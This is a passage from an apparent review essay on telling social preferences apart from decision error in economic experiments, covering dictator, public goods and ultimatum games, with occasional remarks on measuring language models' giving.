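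This arithmetic needs the logit rule, but the basic test does not. A selfish dictator's payoffs are the same at every k, so k cannot change its gifts under any error rule that depends only on its own payoffs. An experimenter should therefore vary the cost of giving and its benefit separately, because raising both in proportion only changes the stakes. *Structural modeling of altruistic giving* (Breitmoser, 2010) relies on this kind of variation to estimate people's errors and their concern for others at the same time.

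The prisoner's dilemma has the same problem. In the previous section's example game, selfish players with λ = 0.2 cooperate 44.7% of the time. Players with λ = 0.5 and an altruism weight of about 0.12 cooperate equally often, so one cooperation rate is not enough to determine both λ and the altruism weight.

A single game can sometimes rule out selfish error without showing which explanation is right. An inequality-averse dictator who makes logit errors chooses larger gifts less often, and the frequency falls more steeply above $5. A selfish dictator with logit errors would not show that kink. But the choice frequencies don't determine all three parameters, because a dictator with λ = 0.5, β = 0.3 and α = 0.5 makes every gift exactly as often as one with λ = 0.6 and α = β = 1/3.

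Responders in the ultimatum game are easier to study, because different offers involve different trade-offs. An inequality-averse responder accepts an offer at its threshold half the time, and higher precision makes its acceptance rate rise more steeply around that point. At λ = 1 and α = 0.5 it accepts $1 only about 5% of the time, compared with 73% for a selfish responder with the same precision. We can therefore estimate both λ and α from a full set of acceptance rates. But the same rates would fit a reciprocal responder, so we would still need a test like the lottery to find out why the responder refuses.

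### Where the errors come in

So far the errors have been shocks to the utility of each option. *The Econometric Modelling of Social Preferences* (Conte and Moffatt, 2010) compares this approach with two others. In one, the player correctly works out the best gift but gives a random amount more or less. In the other, the player always chooses its best gift, but its preferences vary from one decision to the next.

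These approaches differ in what they count as noise. If a dictator's altruism weight is 0.4 in one round and 0.6 in the next, it gives nothing and then everything, and each choice is optimal for its weight at the time. An economist who assumes a fixed weight would call the difference error. Conte and Moffatt point out that varying preferences cannot explain every choice. Sometimes a player claims less than any fairness rule in the model would allow, and then the researcher usually has to add ordinary error as well.

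The choice also affects which motives researchers find. Breitmoser's 2012 paper fitted several kinds of model to dictator games and public goods games. Models with fluctuating altruism did well in the dictator games and badly in the public goods games. In models where players miss their best choice, the estimated motives depended on which rounds he used. Models with shocks to utility gave the most stable results, especially when he let neighboring amounts share a shock, so that a player drawn to $4 by mistake was also more likely to choose $3 or $5.

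### When an objective is more than a description

With enough parameters, a utility function can fit almost any set of choices. Saying that a player "values" the other player's money then only restates what it chose. The claim is more informative if the same ranking of outcomes also explains the player's choices at other prices, in rounds not used in the fit, and in other games.

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) tested whether gifts follow any stable ranking. Under GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, a dictator who picks split A when B was available should not later pick B when A would have left money to spare. The same applies to longer chains of choices. Andreoni and Miller gave 176 students eight or eleven budgets with different costs of giving. Only 18 students broke any of the consistency rules tested, and allowing for a 5% error in each budget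 left three with violations. Simulated dictators who chose at random broke the rules 78% of the time with eight budgets and 95% with eleven, so uniformly random choice explains the students' gifts poorly. Eckel's (2021) review of the experiment, also titled *Giving according to GARP*, concludes that gifts respond to price and budget much as purchases do.

A player can pass this test without caring about anyone else. A perfectly selfish dictator passes, and so does one that always gives away half of its tokens out of habit. Language models might well have this habit and answer "half" to any question about sharing. The habit also produces the same choices as maximizing the product of the two payoffs, since half is the best gift under that objective whatever the tokens are worth to the recipient. So a gift that stays the same as its benefit changes doesn't always come from error, habit or warm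 glow.

Giving the recipient some money beforehand can distinguish the habit from the objective. Suppose the recipient already has $4. A dictator who maximizes the product of final payoffs now gives $3 instead of $5, which leaves both players with $7. A dictator with a habit of giving half still gives $5. A dictator who values only the act of giving also has no reason to change the amount.

Predicting new choices is a stricter test of a model than fitting known ones. In the 2010 paper, Breitmoser fitted models to six of Andreoni and Miller's budgets and used them to predict choices in two others. He compared each model with uniform guessing, which we can score as 0%, and with the actual frequency of every gift, which scores 100%. A standard regression with seven types of people scored 72% when fitted to all the data but only 32% on the two budgets it had not seen. With two types, it fitted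 worse but predicted better. The best models built on utility functions scored about 94% when fitted to all the data and 82% on the unseen budgets. The unseen budgets were also dictator games with the same kind of instructions, so these results provide little evidence about whether people take the same objective into a different game.

Fehr and Schmidt proposed that harder test in 1999. An experimenter would estimate each person's α and β in one game and use them to predict what the same person does in other games. *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011) reports such a test with 61 people, who each played four games over £20. The lowest offer a person would accept in the ultimatum game gave α. For β, each person chose between keeping all £20 and having both players receive the same amount, which varied. Someone indifferent between £20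 for themselves alone and £12 for each player, for example, had a β of 0.4.

The theory predicted the behavior of the group as a whole fairly well. It predicted that the 33 people with β above 0.5 would offer half in the ultimatum game, and 29 people in total did. But only 18 of those 29 were among the 33, and the other 11 were among the 26 people with a lower β. In the public goods game, 20 people had a β so low that the theory predicted they would contribute nothing, but 13 of them contributed. The theory predicted individuals better in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moved first. After the first player cooperated, 16 of the 20 people with a low β defected, compared with 22 of the other 41.

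When Blanco and colleagues fitted a single α, a single β and a logit error to everyone's choices together, all three estimates were clearly above zero. A model can therefore fit pooled choices well and still predict individuals' choices poorly. The same caution applies to estimating an altruism weight and a precision jointly from language models' choices.

People who cooperated after the other player had cooperated also tended to make higher ultimatum offers and contribute more to the public good, so the failure doesn't mean that people were choosing at random. About a third of the participants were either cooperative in all four decisions that Blanco and colleagues compared or uncooperative in all four. They seem to have had stable habits or objectives that α and β did not capture. Blanco and colleagues suspect that reciprocity matters in some games and equality in others. Since each person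 played each game only once, ordinary errors may also have weakened the links between games.

Andreoni and Miller allow preferences to shift with the setting, including how anonymous the players are and how the experimenter words the choice, provided they shift systematically. But if every new wording can bring new preferences, the theory predicts nothing. Fehr and Schmidt discuss evidence that people contribute more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma called the "community game" than in the same game called the "Wall Street Game". They can explain this without changing preferences, because the friendlier name may lead players to expect more cooperation from each other. That explanation isn't available in a dictator game, where the recipient has nothing to decide. If a new name with the same payoffs changes how much a dictator gives, either the name changed the dictator's objective or the gift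 never depended on the payoffs alone.

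## Human contributions and gifts: kindness, confusion or error

In a linear public goods game, confusion and kindness both raise contributions above the benchmark of zero. *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (Andreoni, 1995) reports that people in earlier experiments began by contributing about half of their endowment, but only 15 to 25% by the tenth round. Nobody knew how much of either figure was due to generosity. Economists tried to find out by changing who gains from a contribution, or how much they gain.

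### Paying players by rank

Andreoni compared three versions of the game, with 40 students in each. They played ten rounds in groups of five, and a computer reshuffled the groups after every round. Each student had 60 tokens per round and earned one cent for each token they kept. Each token they contributed earned half a cent for every member of the group.

In the Regular version, players received what they earned. In the Rank version, the player with the highest earnings in the group received 95 cents, and the others received 87, 80, 73 and 65 cents in order. Contributing nothing was still the way to come first. But the payments to a group always added up to $4, so a contribution could only move money between players, and a player who wanted to make the group richer had no reason to contribute. A third version, RegRank, told players their rank but paid them as in Regular, which shows how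 much of the difference between the other two versions comes from seeing one's rank.

| Version | Average contribution | First round | Tenth round | Share of players contributing something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 44% | 56% | 27% | 72% |
| RegRank | 23% | 46% | 9% | 57% |
| Rank | 13% | 33% | 5% | 26% |

Andreoni counted the contributors in Rank as confused and the additional ones in RegRank as kind. The further contributors in Regular could have been either, because seeing a rank might clear up confusion or weaken the wish to help. Averaged over the rounds, 33% of contributors were confused, 43% were kind and 23% could have been either. The confused share fell from 81% in the first round to 14% in the last. The kind share rose to about 60% by the fifth round and was lower afterwards. Andreoni suggested that people who had worked out the game tried to cooperate at first, then gave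 up when others didn't.

The split between kindness and confusion is less clear when measured in tokens. Players in the Regular condition contributed 44% of their tokens. Of those 44 percentage points, 10 count as kindness and 13 as confusion, which leaves almost half unexplained.

Some contributions counted as confusion were deliberate. One student in Rank contributed everything in the later rounds to "give others a chance". A player who enjoys the act of giving would also contribute in Rank and be counted as confused.

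There may also be a bias in the other direction, if people make mistakes more often when they cost less. When the other four players contribute nothing, contributing one token costs a player half a cent in RegRank. In Rank it costs 15 cents, because the player drops from a five-way tie worth 80 cents to last place at 65. Under the logit rule, a selfish player with λ = 0.5, with payoffs in cents, contributes nothing 22% of the time in RegRank and 97% of the time in Rank. Part of the gap that Andreoni attributed to kindness could therefore be errors by selfish players, which are rarer in Rank because they cost more. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998) also argue, in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, that rank payment changes the whole structure of the game, so the contributions that remain may not measure the errors in the ordinary version.

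### Computer partners

Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, compared a game among people with a version that had the same payments but no other people who could benefit. Twenty students played in groups of four, and another 32 each played with three computer players. Everyone had 50 tokens per round for ten rounds, and each contributed token returned half its value to every group member. The computers followed a fixed schedule that matched, player for player, what people had contributed in the same round of the human game. Before choosing, students saw the computers' total for that round and a reminder that they could not change it. A mistake cost the same in both versions, which avoids the problem with rank payment.

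Students contributed 52.8% of their tokens when they played with people and 28.6% when they played with computers. Houser and Kurzban concluded that confusion accounts for 54% of contributions in the game with people. Between the first and last rounds, contributions fell from 46% to 14% with computers and from 62% to 51% with people. Because the gap grew from 16 to 37 percentage points, Houser and Kurzban attributed the whole decline to students becoming less confused.

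This subtraction assumes that people are equally confused in both versions. Seeing the computers' total in advance may make the incentives clearer, in which case the method understates confusion. It overstates confusion if students playing with computers contributed to avoid looking greedy, to save the experimenters money, or because they didn't believe the instructions. The human groups also stayed together for all ten rounds, so a selfish player had some reason to contribute to encourage the others. That reason disappears in the last round, but the gap was still 37 points.

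Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008) replied in a comment on the paper. They withheld the information that players needed to understand the game, so that players could learn only while confused. This kind of learning explained 41% of the change in contributions in the ordinary game. They regard this figure as a lower bound, so their result is compatible with Houser and Kurzban's, but disappointed cooperators could still account for some of the change.

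### A new price in every round

Experimenters can also look for errors by making contribution the selfish choice in some rounds. In *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993) put people in groups of four. In every round, each player got a new private value for keeping a token, drawn at random from 1 to 20 units of experimental currency. A contributed token paid V units to each group member, where V was 3, 6, 10 or 15. A selfish player contributes whenever keeping a token is worth less than V.

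Even when players would have earned more by contributing their tokens, they kept them in 4% of decisions. Keeping them hurt both the player and the group, so neither selfishness nor kindness explains it, and error is the only explanation left apart from spite.

Varying the value of keeping a token separates motives to give from noise. As that value rises, the contribution rate drops from near 100% to near zero. A motive to give moves this drop to higher values, whereas noise makes it more gradual. Andreoni's game used only one value, so it showed only one point on the curve.

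The best single cut-off for all the decisions was 1.1 times V, close to the selfish cut-off of exactly V, and it misclassified 12.5% of them. In a statistical model that allowed for experience, new players contributed half the time at 1.64 times V and experienced players at 1.40 times V. The curve was also steeper for experienced players. In the published article, *Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments* (1997), Palfrey and Prisbrey found a warm glow that was small on average and varied between people, and they rejected altruism as an explanation.

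People were much more selfish in this design than in earlier experiments. When Palfrey and Prisbrey gave everyone the same fixed value in their own laboratory, contributions started high and fell, as they had elsewhere. They couldn't explain the difference, though they thought a new value in each round might speed up learning or prevent boredom. They also contrasted their 4% error rate with Japanese experiments by Saijo and Yamaguchi, where people contributed only 58% of their tokens even though contributing was the selfish choice. Those players had 20 seconds per decision and played in groups of seven. An error rate estimated in one version of the game may therefore be badly wrong for another.

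### Altruism, warm glow and error in one equilibrium

Anderson and colleagues combine the competing explanations in one logit equilibrium model. A player values their own payoff, plus w times the payoff of each other player, plus a warm glow of g for each dollar contributed. The player would give up w dollars to raise someone else's payoff by $1, and w equals a/(1 − a), where a is the altruism weight.

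With n players and a marginal per-capita return of m, contributing a dollar costs the player 1 − m and gives m to each of the n − 1 others. The probability of contributing x is then proportional to

exp(−λ[1 − m − g − wm(n − 1)]x).

The others' contributions add the same amount to the utility of every option, so they cancel, and players need no beliefs about each other.

For a selfish player, w and g are zero and only 1 − m remains in the brackets. Contributing costs less when the return m is higher, so mistakes become more common. At λ = 38 per dollar and an endowment of 25 cents, raising m from 0.3 to 0.75 increases a selfish player's average contribution from 15% to 32%. Error alone explains why people regularly contribute more when the return is higher, which the payoff-maximizing benchmark doesn't predict.

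Neither error nor warm glow alone can explain an effect of group size, because group size does not change the incentives of a player who puts no weight on others' payoffs (w = 0). An altruist contributes more in a larger group because each dollar helps more people.

Anderson and colleagues fitted the model without warm glow to the last five rounds of experiments by Mark Isaac, James Walker and others. They estimated λ at about 38 per dollar and w at 0.067, which means a typical player would give up about 7 cents to give someone else a dollar (a ≈ 0.06). The table uses these estimates in the formula with m = 0.3, counting each token as one cent.

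| Group size | Endowment in tokens | Observed contribution | Altruism and error | Error only, same λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62 | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| 10 | 25 | 23% | 19% | 15% |
| 40 | 50 | 58% | 63% | 7% |

Error can produce much of the increase in contributions from groups of four to groups of ten, because players in the larger groups had smaller endowments and therefore less to lose from a mistake. The groups of 40 are better evidence of altruism. Players in them contributed more than half of their endowment on average, even though each dollar contributed cost them 70 cents. Selfish players who make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones would contribute less than half on average.

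The model does worse at a return of 0.75. It predicts that contributions rise from 42% to 56% as groups grow from four to ten, but group size had no effect in the data. Anderson and colleagues found no altruism when they used only those sessions. The model also leaves out attempts to influence others over repeated rounds.

When Anderson and colleagues added warm glow to their model, its estimated effect was negative and not statistically significant. The estimates of altruism and warm glow had a correlation of −0.98, so they could hardly separate the two effects. Palfrey and Prisbrey's data also make the two hard to separate. With V = 10, their average warm glow of about 2.2 units implies that people contribute when a token is worth less than 12.2, while an altruism weight w of 0.067 implies a cut-off of 12. Across all four values of V, Anderson and colleagues found only three combinations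 of V and token value where the two rules clearly disagree, and they doubted that the conflict between the studies was real.

### Changing cost and benefit separately

Raising the return m both lowers the giver's cost of contributing and increases the benefit to everyone else. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, varied the cost and the benefit separately. They asked 32 students to make ten decisions, each about how many of 25 tokens to contribute. A kept token was worth 5 cents. A contributed token returned 2 or 4 cents to the giver, for a net cost of 3 cents or 1 cent, and gave each other group member from 2 to 12 cents. The students did not learn the others' choices between decisions, and only one decision, chosen by a die roll, counted.

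| Group size | Net cost per token | Gain to each other member | Average tokens contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3¢ | 6¢ | 7.7 |
| 4 | 3¢ | 2¢ | 4.9 |
| 4 | 3¢ | 6¢ | 10.5 |
| 2 | 1¢ | 2¢ | 6.7 |
| 2 | 1¢ | 4¢ | 12.4 |
| 2 | 1¢ | 6¢ | 11.7 |
| 2 | 1¢ | 12¢ | 14.5 |
| 4 | 1¢ | 2¢ | 10.7 |
| 4 | 1¢ | 4¢ | 10.6 |
| 4 | 1¢ | 6¢ | 14.3 |

In groups of four where contributing a token cost 3 cents, average contributions rose from 4.9 to 10.5 tokens when the gain to each other member rose from 2 to 6 cents. A selfish player's errors would depend only on the cost, so they would not have changed. Lowering the cost from 3 cents to 1 while keeping the others' gain at 2 cents had a similar effect, which both altruism and noise predict. Varying both the cost and the others' gain lets us solve for the altruism and noise parameters, as with the dictator in the previous section whose gifts were increased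 before they reached the recipient.

Goeree and colleagues estimated w at 0.10 (a ≈ 0.09) and λ at about 5 per dollar, far below the 38 that Anderson and colleagues found. But each decision in Goeree's experiment had only a one-in-ten chance of counting toward payment. If the students took this into account, their choices imply a λ of about 53 per dollar of expected payoff, so the two groups of participants may have been similarly precise.

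A model with warm glow but no altruism fitted worse than the altruism model, and adding warm glow to the altruism model barely improved it. In a later experiment, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie also found that warm glow was weak and that altruism explained most giving. Inequality aversion explained Goeree and colleagues' data poorly, since the estimates implied that people liked others to be ahead of them.

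The altruism model predicts average contributions much better than single choices. Log-likelihood measures how probable a model makes the observed choices, and values closer to zero are better. On single choices, the altruism model scores −1,011, while picking every amount with equal probability would score −1,043. When Goeree and colleagues gave each person a separate w, leaving out three who never contributed, the score was −847, against −945 for random choice by the same people. Individual values of w ranged from −0.5 to 0.45. Much of what looks like noise in a pooled model can therefore be stable differences between people.

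Andreoni and Miller varied what a token was worth to each player in dictator games. With 60 tokens worth one point to either player, dictators passed 14.6 on average. They passed 19.4 when each token was worth two points to the recipient. Errors by selfish players cannot explain that increase, because dictators gave up one point per token in both cases. When a token was worth two points to the dictator and one to the recipient, they passed 12.7.

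These averages combine people who responded in opposite ways. About 23% of the dictators kept everything at every price. Another 14% always equalized the payoffs, so they passed fewer tokens (20 instead of 30) when tokens became worth more to the recipient. About 6% gave the tokens to whoever gained most from them. An average altruism weight doesn't describe any of these groups well.

### Do conditional cooperators misunderstand the game?

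Many economists believe that people contribute to public goods only if others do too. In the usual test, participants state how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of the group. A selfish player who understands the game answers zero every time. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2020) report in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* that about a quarter of people in such experiments roughly match the others' contributions.

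Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found that people divide into the same types when they play with computers. Matching a computer's contributions benefits no other person, so they argue that apparent cooperators may misunderstand how to earn the most money. The later study *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* tested why contributions fall over time. Contributions fell faster when people received information about payoffs, whereas information about what others contributed had little or no effect. If contributions fell because cooperators become frustrated, as Andreoni proposed, we would expect the reverse.

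The later study acknowledges the objection that a game with computers isn't the same as a game with people. People may match a computer out of a habit learned with other people. They may also be anchoring, which means giving an answer closer to a number they have just seen. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* lists anchoring and confusion among the causes of matching that remain after other motives are accounted for. Neither habit nor anchoring requires misunderstanding the payoffs. But a habit that works the same way when nobody can benefit is poor evidence that the player values other people's payoffs.

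The evidence from computer partners also has limits. People may fall into the same types when they play with computers but still contribute less, as they did in Houser and Kurzban's experiment. Andreoni tested his participants' understanding after the tenth round. In the Regular version, 38 of 40 could say which choice earned the most, yet 22 had just contributed something. The questionnaire itself may have cleared up some confusion, but probably not for that many people.

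In the experiments that varied payoffs, people seem to respond to what others gain, but misunderstanding could produce some of this response. A player who wrongly thinks they share in the others' gains will contribute more when those gains rise. Varying the gains of computer partners would test for this mistake. Andreoni and Miller's dictators are less likely to make it, because they divide tokens with one other person rather than contribute to a common pot.

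### Where the noise enters

The previous section described three places where a model can include noise, and each leads to a different reading of Goeree and colleagues' data. Goeree and colleagues add the noise to utility. In their account, the typical student would give up 10 cents for someone else to get a dollar, and often makes mistakes.

Suppose instead that students make no mistakes but their w changes from one decision to the next. A student then contributes all 25 tokens if w exceeds the cost of a token divided by the total gain to others, and nothing otherwise. In three of the ten decisions this threshold is 0.50, and students contributed about a quarter of their tokens. So in about a quarter of those decisions, a student must have been willing to give up at least 50 cents to give others a dollar. In the two decisions with a threshold of 0.083, students contributed half of their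 tokens, which puts the median w near 0.08. The typical student looks about as altruistic as before, but many large contributions that counted as mistakes now count as strong generosity. This account cannot be complete, because many students contributed amounts between zero and 25.

Students could also miss their best contribution by a random amount. If w is 0.10, the best contribution is zero in seven of the ten decisions. If the typical miss were the same size in every decision, the average contribution would be the same in all seven, but the averages ranged from 4.9 to 12.4 tokens. A researcher who modeled noise this way would have to change the students' objective to fit the data. Breitmoser's estimates from models of this kind were also unstable (see the previous section).

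Researchers also label the same kind of noise differently. Palfrey and Prisbrey let the warm glow vary at random between decisions and called the random part "altruism", whereas Anderson and colleagues called a random term in utility "error".

A player may misunderstand the rules before making any choice. Someone who believes that each token contributed to Houser and Kurzban's game returns 1.2 tokens to them will contribute everything in every round. Their play is precise and consistent, and it would pass a test for stable preferences. A model built on the assumption that the player read the rules correctly would estimate a high altruism weight.

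## Human offers and rejections in the ultimatum game

People refuse about one offer in six in the ultimatum game. A responder who turns down $1 out of $10 loses only $1, so the refusal could be a mistake. It could also be deliberate, since it takes $9 away from a proposer who made a low offer. The risk of refusal also makes generous offers harder to interpret, because a proposer may be generous only to avoid being refused.

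### Refusals that survive because they cost little

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, argue that people could stay ready to refuse low offers without any concern for fairness, because this readiness rarely costs them anything. They simulated a large population of proposers and a large population of responders, who split a pie of 40 units. Each proposer had a fixed offer and each responder a fixed minimum acceptable offer. Strategies that earned more than average spread through their population, as if people were copying what worked. But a fraction δ of learners mistook the game for some other one and picked up a strategy at random. If x_i is the share of proposers who offer i units, π_i is what that offer earns and π̄ is the average earnings of all proposers, the share changes at the rate

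(1 − δ)x_i(π_i − π̄) + δ(1/40 − x_i).

The first term makes profitable offers more common, and the second moves all 40 offers towards being equally common. Responders followed the same rule with their own δ.

When both populations were equally noisy, almost all proposers ended up offering 7 units, whether δ was 10% or 0.01%. They offered 9 units (22.5% of the pie) when responders were ten or more times as noisy as proposers. When proposers were a hundred times as noisy as responders, offers fell to the benchmark of one unit.

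A smaller game shows why. The proposer can offer an even split of 4 units, which the responder always accepts, or try to keep 3 and offer 1. The low offer earns the proposer more on average only if responders accept it more than two thirds of the time. Suppose nearly all proposers currently offer the even split. Responders who would refuse the low offer then lose almost nothing, because they rarely receive it. They have little reason to change, and random errors move the share of refusers towards one half. When half of responders refuse, the low offer earns the proposer 1.5 units on average instead of 2, so proposers stay with the even split. For small amounts of noise, this outcome is stable if responders are more than about 5.8 times as noisy as proposers. It is no longer stable if a successful low offer pays the proposer 5 units instead of 3, because the low offer is then worth making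 even when half of responders refuse it.

Gale and colleagues expect responders to be noisier because they have less at stake when offers are low. When they made errors more common at lower stakes, the usual offer was 9 units in all 16 cases they report. They warn against attaching importance to that number, since a different distribution of errors would change it. However, making even splits a common error did not raise the offer to half. The outcome hardly changed when up to 95% of the learners who misread the game adopted an even split, because responders who insisted on half earned too little for that strategy to spread.

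The simulated responders also almost never refuse an offer once the populations settle, because proposers stop making offers that anyone would refuse. Gale and colleagues therefore treat the refusals and varied offers seen in laboratories as signs of unfinished learning. In their view, people start with habits from everyday bargaining, where refusing a bad deal can build a reputation for toughness or leave time to find a better one. They think people bring up fairness afterwards to explain what they have learned to do. They also object that a theorist who is free to choose the fairness rule can explain almost any outcome.

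Akdeniz and van Veelen found that much of the generosity in this model comes from how it represents errors. A learner who errs draws a new strategy at random from the whole range. These draws average close to half the pie, which raises both offers and minimum acceptable offers. When they let errors move a strategy only a few units up or down, producing the same average offers required a much higher error rate.

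### The minimums people set

Their main objection applies to any model in which a player never gains by refusing money. In both Gale and colleagues' simulations and the version of selfish quantal response that Yi studied, each higher minimum acceptable offer should be less common than the one below it.

Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled eight studies that asked responders for the smallest offer they would accept or for a decision on every possible offer. More people had a minimum between 25% and 50% of the pie than below 25%. They also pooled eleven papers in which responders saw an actual offer before deciding. Responders accepted offers of zero significantly less than half the time and refused the lowest positive offers more often than not. Selfish responders with logit errors would do neither, even if some were much noisier than others.

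Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2005), in *Actions and Beliefs*, report answers that show the observed shape clearly. They ran the game over the internet with a representative sample of the Dutch population. Proposers divided €10 and could choose from eight offers, which did not include an exactly even split. Responders said in advance whether they would accept each one. Leaving out ten people whose answers followed no clear pattern, the lowest offers that responders accepted were as follows:

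| Lowest offer accepted | Number of responders |
|---|---|
| €0 | 20 |
| €1.50 | 33 |
| €3.00 | 52 |
| €4.50 | 198 |
| €5.50 | 20 |
| More than €5.50 | 2 |

If responders were selfish and rejected offers only by mistake, the numbers would fall from the top of the table to the bottom. Instead, they rise up to €4.50, which is the lowest acceptable offer for 61% of these responders. Only 15% of all responders would accept €1.50. Refusing €1.50 loses little money, but that alone cannot explain why most people would refuse it.

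Many of the Dutch responders also refused generous offers. About 32% refused €7.00, 42% refused €8.50 and 45% refused the whole €10. Errors by selfish responders don't fit this pattern, because they should become rarer as the offer rises. The usual form of inequality aversion doesn't fit it either. Accepting €7.00 puts the responder €4 ahead, so a responder would refuse it only if 7 − 4β were negative, which requires β to be above 1.75. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is below 1. When Bellemare and colleagues estimated β without that limit, it exceeded 1 for more than 60% of the population.

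These estimates may exaggerate how much people dislike being ahead. Proposers hardly ever offer €10, so a responder loses almost nothing on average by saying in advance that they would refuse it, and an acceptance rate of 55% is close to what random answers would produce. But about 43% of responders accepted offers in the middle and refused those at both ends, and only 3% gave answers with no pattern. The answers as a whole were therefore not random, since tossing a coin for each of the eight offers would rarely produce such orderly results. Many of the 43% seem to have followed a rule of accepting only roughly equal splits, whatever they would have felt about actually receiving €10.

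Whether people refuse an offer also depends on how it was chosen. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite a 1995 experiment by Sally Blount in which refusal rates depended on whether the other player or a computer made the proposal. In a 2003 experiment by Armin Falk and colleagues, refusal rates depended on what other offers the proposer could have made. As in the earlier lottery example, these results favor reciprocity over inequality aversion. They also count against selfish error, because a refusal costs the responder the same amount in each case.

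Akdeniz and van Veelen suggest that such a disposition could have evolved because responders known for it receive better offers. In their simulations, proposers sometimes learn a responder's minimum before making an offer. They then offer more to responders with high minimums, although each refusal still loses the responder money. When proposers learn minimums more often, average minimums rise, and so do offers from proposers who don't know the responder's minimum. Gale and colleagues also explain refusals by their consequences, but in their model refusing survives because it loses responders almost nothing. Both accounts explain where refusals come from, but they don't show whether someone who refuses today wants to punish the proposer. The experiments with computers and restricted choices provide more direct evidence on that.

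### Adding a competitor

In *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition*, Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2008) separated errors from concern for fairness by adding players to the game. They recruited 238 students in Zurich to play one of four versions for 20 rounds, with new partners each round. The amount to be split was always 100 units. The ordinary version had one proposer and one responder. Another version had two responders, and another had five. In both, the proposer made a single offer to all the responders, who decided at the same time. If several accepted, the computer picked one at random to receive the offer, and the others got nothing. In the last version, two proposers made offers to one responder, who could accept one or reject both.

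Competition between responders should lower offers whether responders refuse by mistake or to punish the proposer. If each responder independently refuses a particular offer half the time, five responders will all refuse it only 3% of the time, so a proposer facing five responders can offer less than a proposer facing one.

The two explanations predict different behavior from each responder. For example, a selfish responder with λ = 0.25 per unit who is playing alone and is offered 10 units loses all 10 by refusing, and does so by mistake 7.6% of the time. If a second responder is sure to accept, accepting brings only an even chance of the 10 units. Refusing then loses only 5 units on average, so the refusal rate rises to 22%.

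An inequality-averse responder with α = 1 would refuse the 10 units as the only responder, because accepting leaves the proposer 80 units ahead. If a competing responder is sure to accept, the proposer gets 90 units anyway. Refusing then neither prevents the unequal outcome nor punishes the proposer, and it gives up the chance of 10 units, so this responder accepts.

In the experiment, individual responders refused less often when they had competitors. All responders in the ordinary version refused offers below 10 units, but only 50 to 78% did when responders competed. Controlling for the size of the offer, the refusal rate was 27 percentage points lower with two responders than with one, and 53 points lower with five. This decrease contradicts selfish choice with a fixed amount of error, and so does the 100% refusal rate, even though the money was trivial. The whole pie in the ordinary version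 was worth 2.40 Swiss francs, so refusing 10 units cost about 20 US cents.

Fischbacher and colleagues also asked competing responders what they expected the others to do. Those who thought that all the others would refuse were about 41 percentage points more likely to refuse. Once the analysis included these beliefs, the number of competitors made no significant difference. This supports the idea that responders refuse when they think refusing will have an effect. But the study did not assign beliefs at random. Someone who finds an offer insulting may assume that others do too, which would produce some of this association even if the belief had no effect on the decision.

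The next table compares average accepted offers with two predictions that assume players make no errors. For the inequality-aversion prediction, Fischbacher and colleagues used the mixture of types that Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999, in which 30% of people are selfish and the rest have α of 0.5, 1 or 4. The last column shows which offer earned proposers the most, given how the other players behaved.

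| Version | Payoff-maximizing benchmark | Inequality aversion | Observed, all rounds | Observed, last round | Most profitable offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposer, one responder | 0–1 | 43 | 43 | 41 | 50 |
| Two responders | 0–1 | 17 | 26 | 19 | 5 |
| Five responders | 0–1 | 4 | 16 | 14 | 5 |
| Two proposers | 98–100 | At least 98 | 70 | 78 | 65–70 |

With two responders, the figure of 5 units rests on few offers, and offering 20 was almost as profitable.

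Under the benchmark, a single responder already gets almost nothing, so competition between responders could not lower the offer further. Yet adding a second responder cut the average accepted offer by more than half by the last round. In the ordinary version, with one responder, offers showed no clear trend over the 20 rounds. This counts somewhat against the idea that learning gradually lowers generous offers, although 20 rounds may be too few. The simulations of Gale and colleagues usually settled at about 9 units out of 40 after what they roughly count as 12 to 15 rounds of learning, but the simulations started from evenly spread strategies rather than from everyday norms.

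Inequality aversion without errors predicts behavior poorly when two proposers compete, because it implies that they will offer the responder nearly everything, as in Fehr and Schmidt's market. Errors weaken the incentive to outbid. If the rival sometimes offers only 60, an offer of 70 has a fair chance of winning and leaves the proposer 30. The responder may also accept the lower offer by mistake. Both proposers therefore have a reason to bid less, and each one's lower bids give the other further reason to do so.

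### Fitting fairness and error together

Fischbacher and colleagues next put the 1999 mixture of types into a logit equilibrium. The mixture fixed α and β in advance, which partly answers the complaint that fairness theories can explain anything. They estimated only the amount of error, using the offers from the last ten rounds and requiring the same value in all four versions. They compared the result with a logit equilibrium in which everyone is selfish.

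| Version | Errors only | Inequality aversion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proposer, one responder | Offers too spread out | Good fit | Good fit |
| Two responders | Good fit | Right direction, imprecise | Good fit |
| Five responders | Good fit | Right direction, imprecise | Good fit |
| Two proposers | Offers too spread out | Offers far too high | Good fit |

The selfish model needed about twice as much error as the combined model, with an estimated λ of 2.1 per franc rather than 4.2. In the ordinary version, these values correspond to about 0.5 and 1.0 per dollar for a $10 pie. At 0.5, a selfish proposer who faces an equally noisy selfish responder does best by offering just over a fifth of the pie. In the experiment, 69% of offers in the last ten rounds were between 40 and 50 units, and almost none were higher. The selfish model can raise the average offer to 40 only with errors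 so large that many proposers would offer more than half.

To check that the difference was not due to chance, Fischbacher and colleagues repeated the estimation on 100 random resamples of the groups that had played together. The combined model fitted better in all 100. They concluded that the model needs concern for fairness to predict correctly how responders react to competition, and errors to predict correctly how competing proposers behave.

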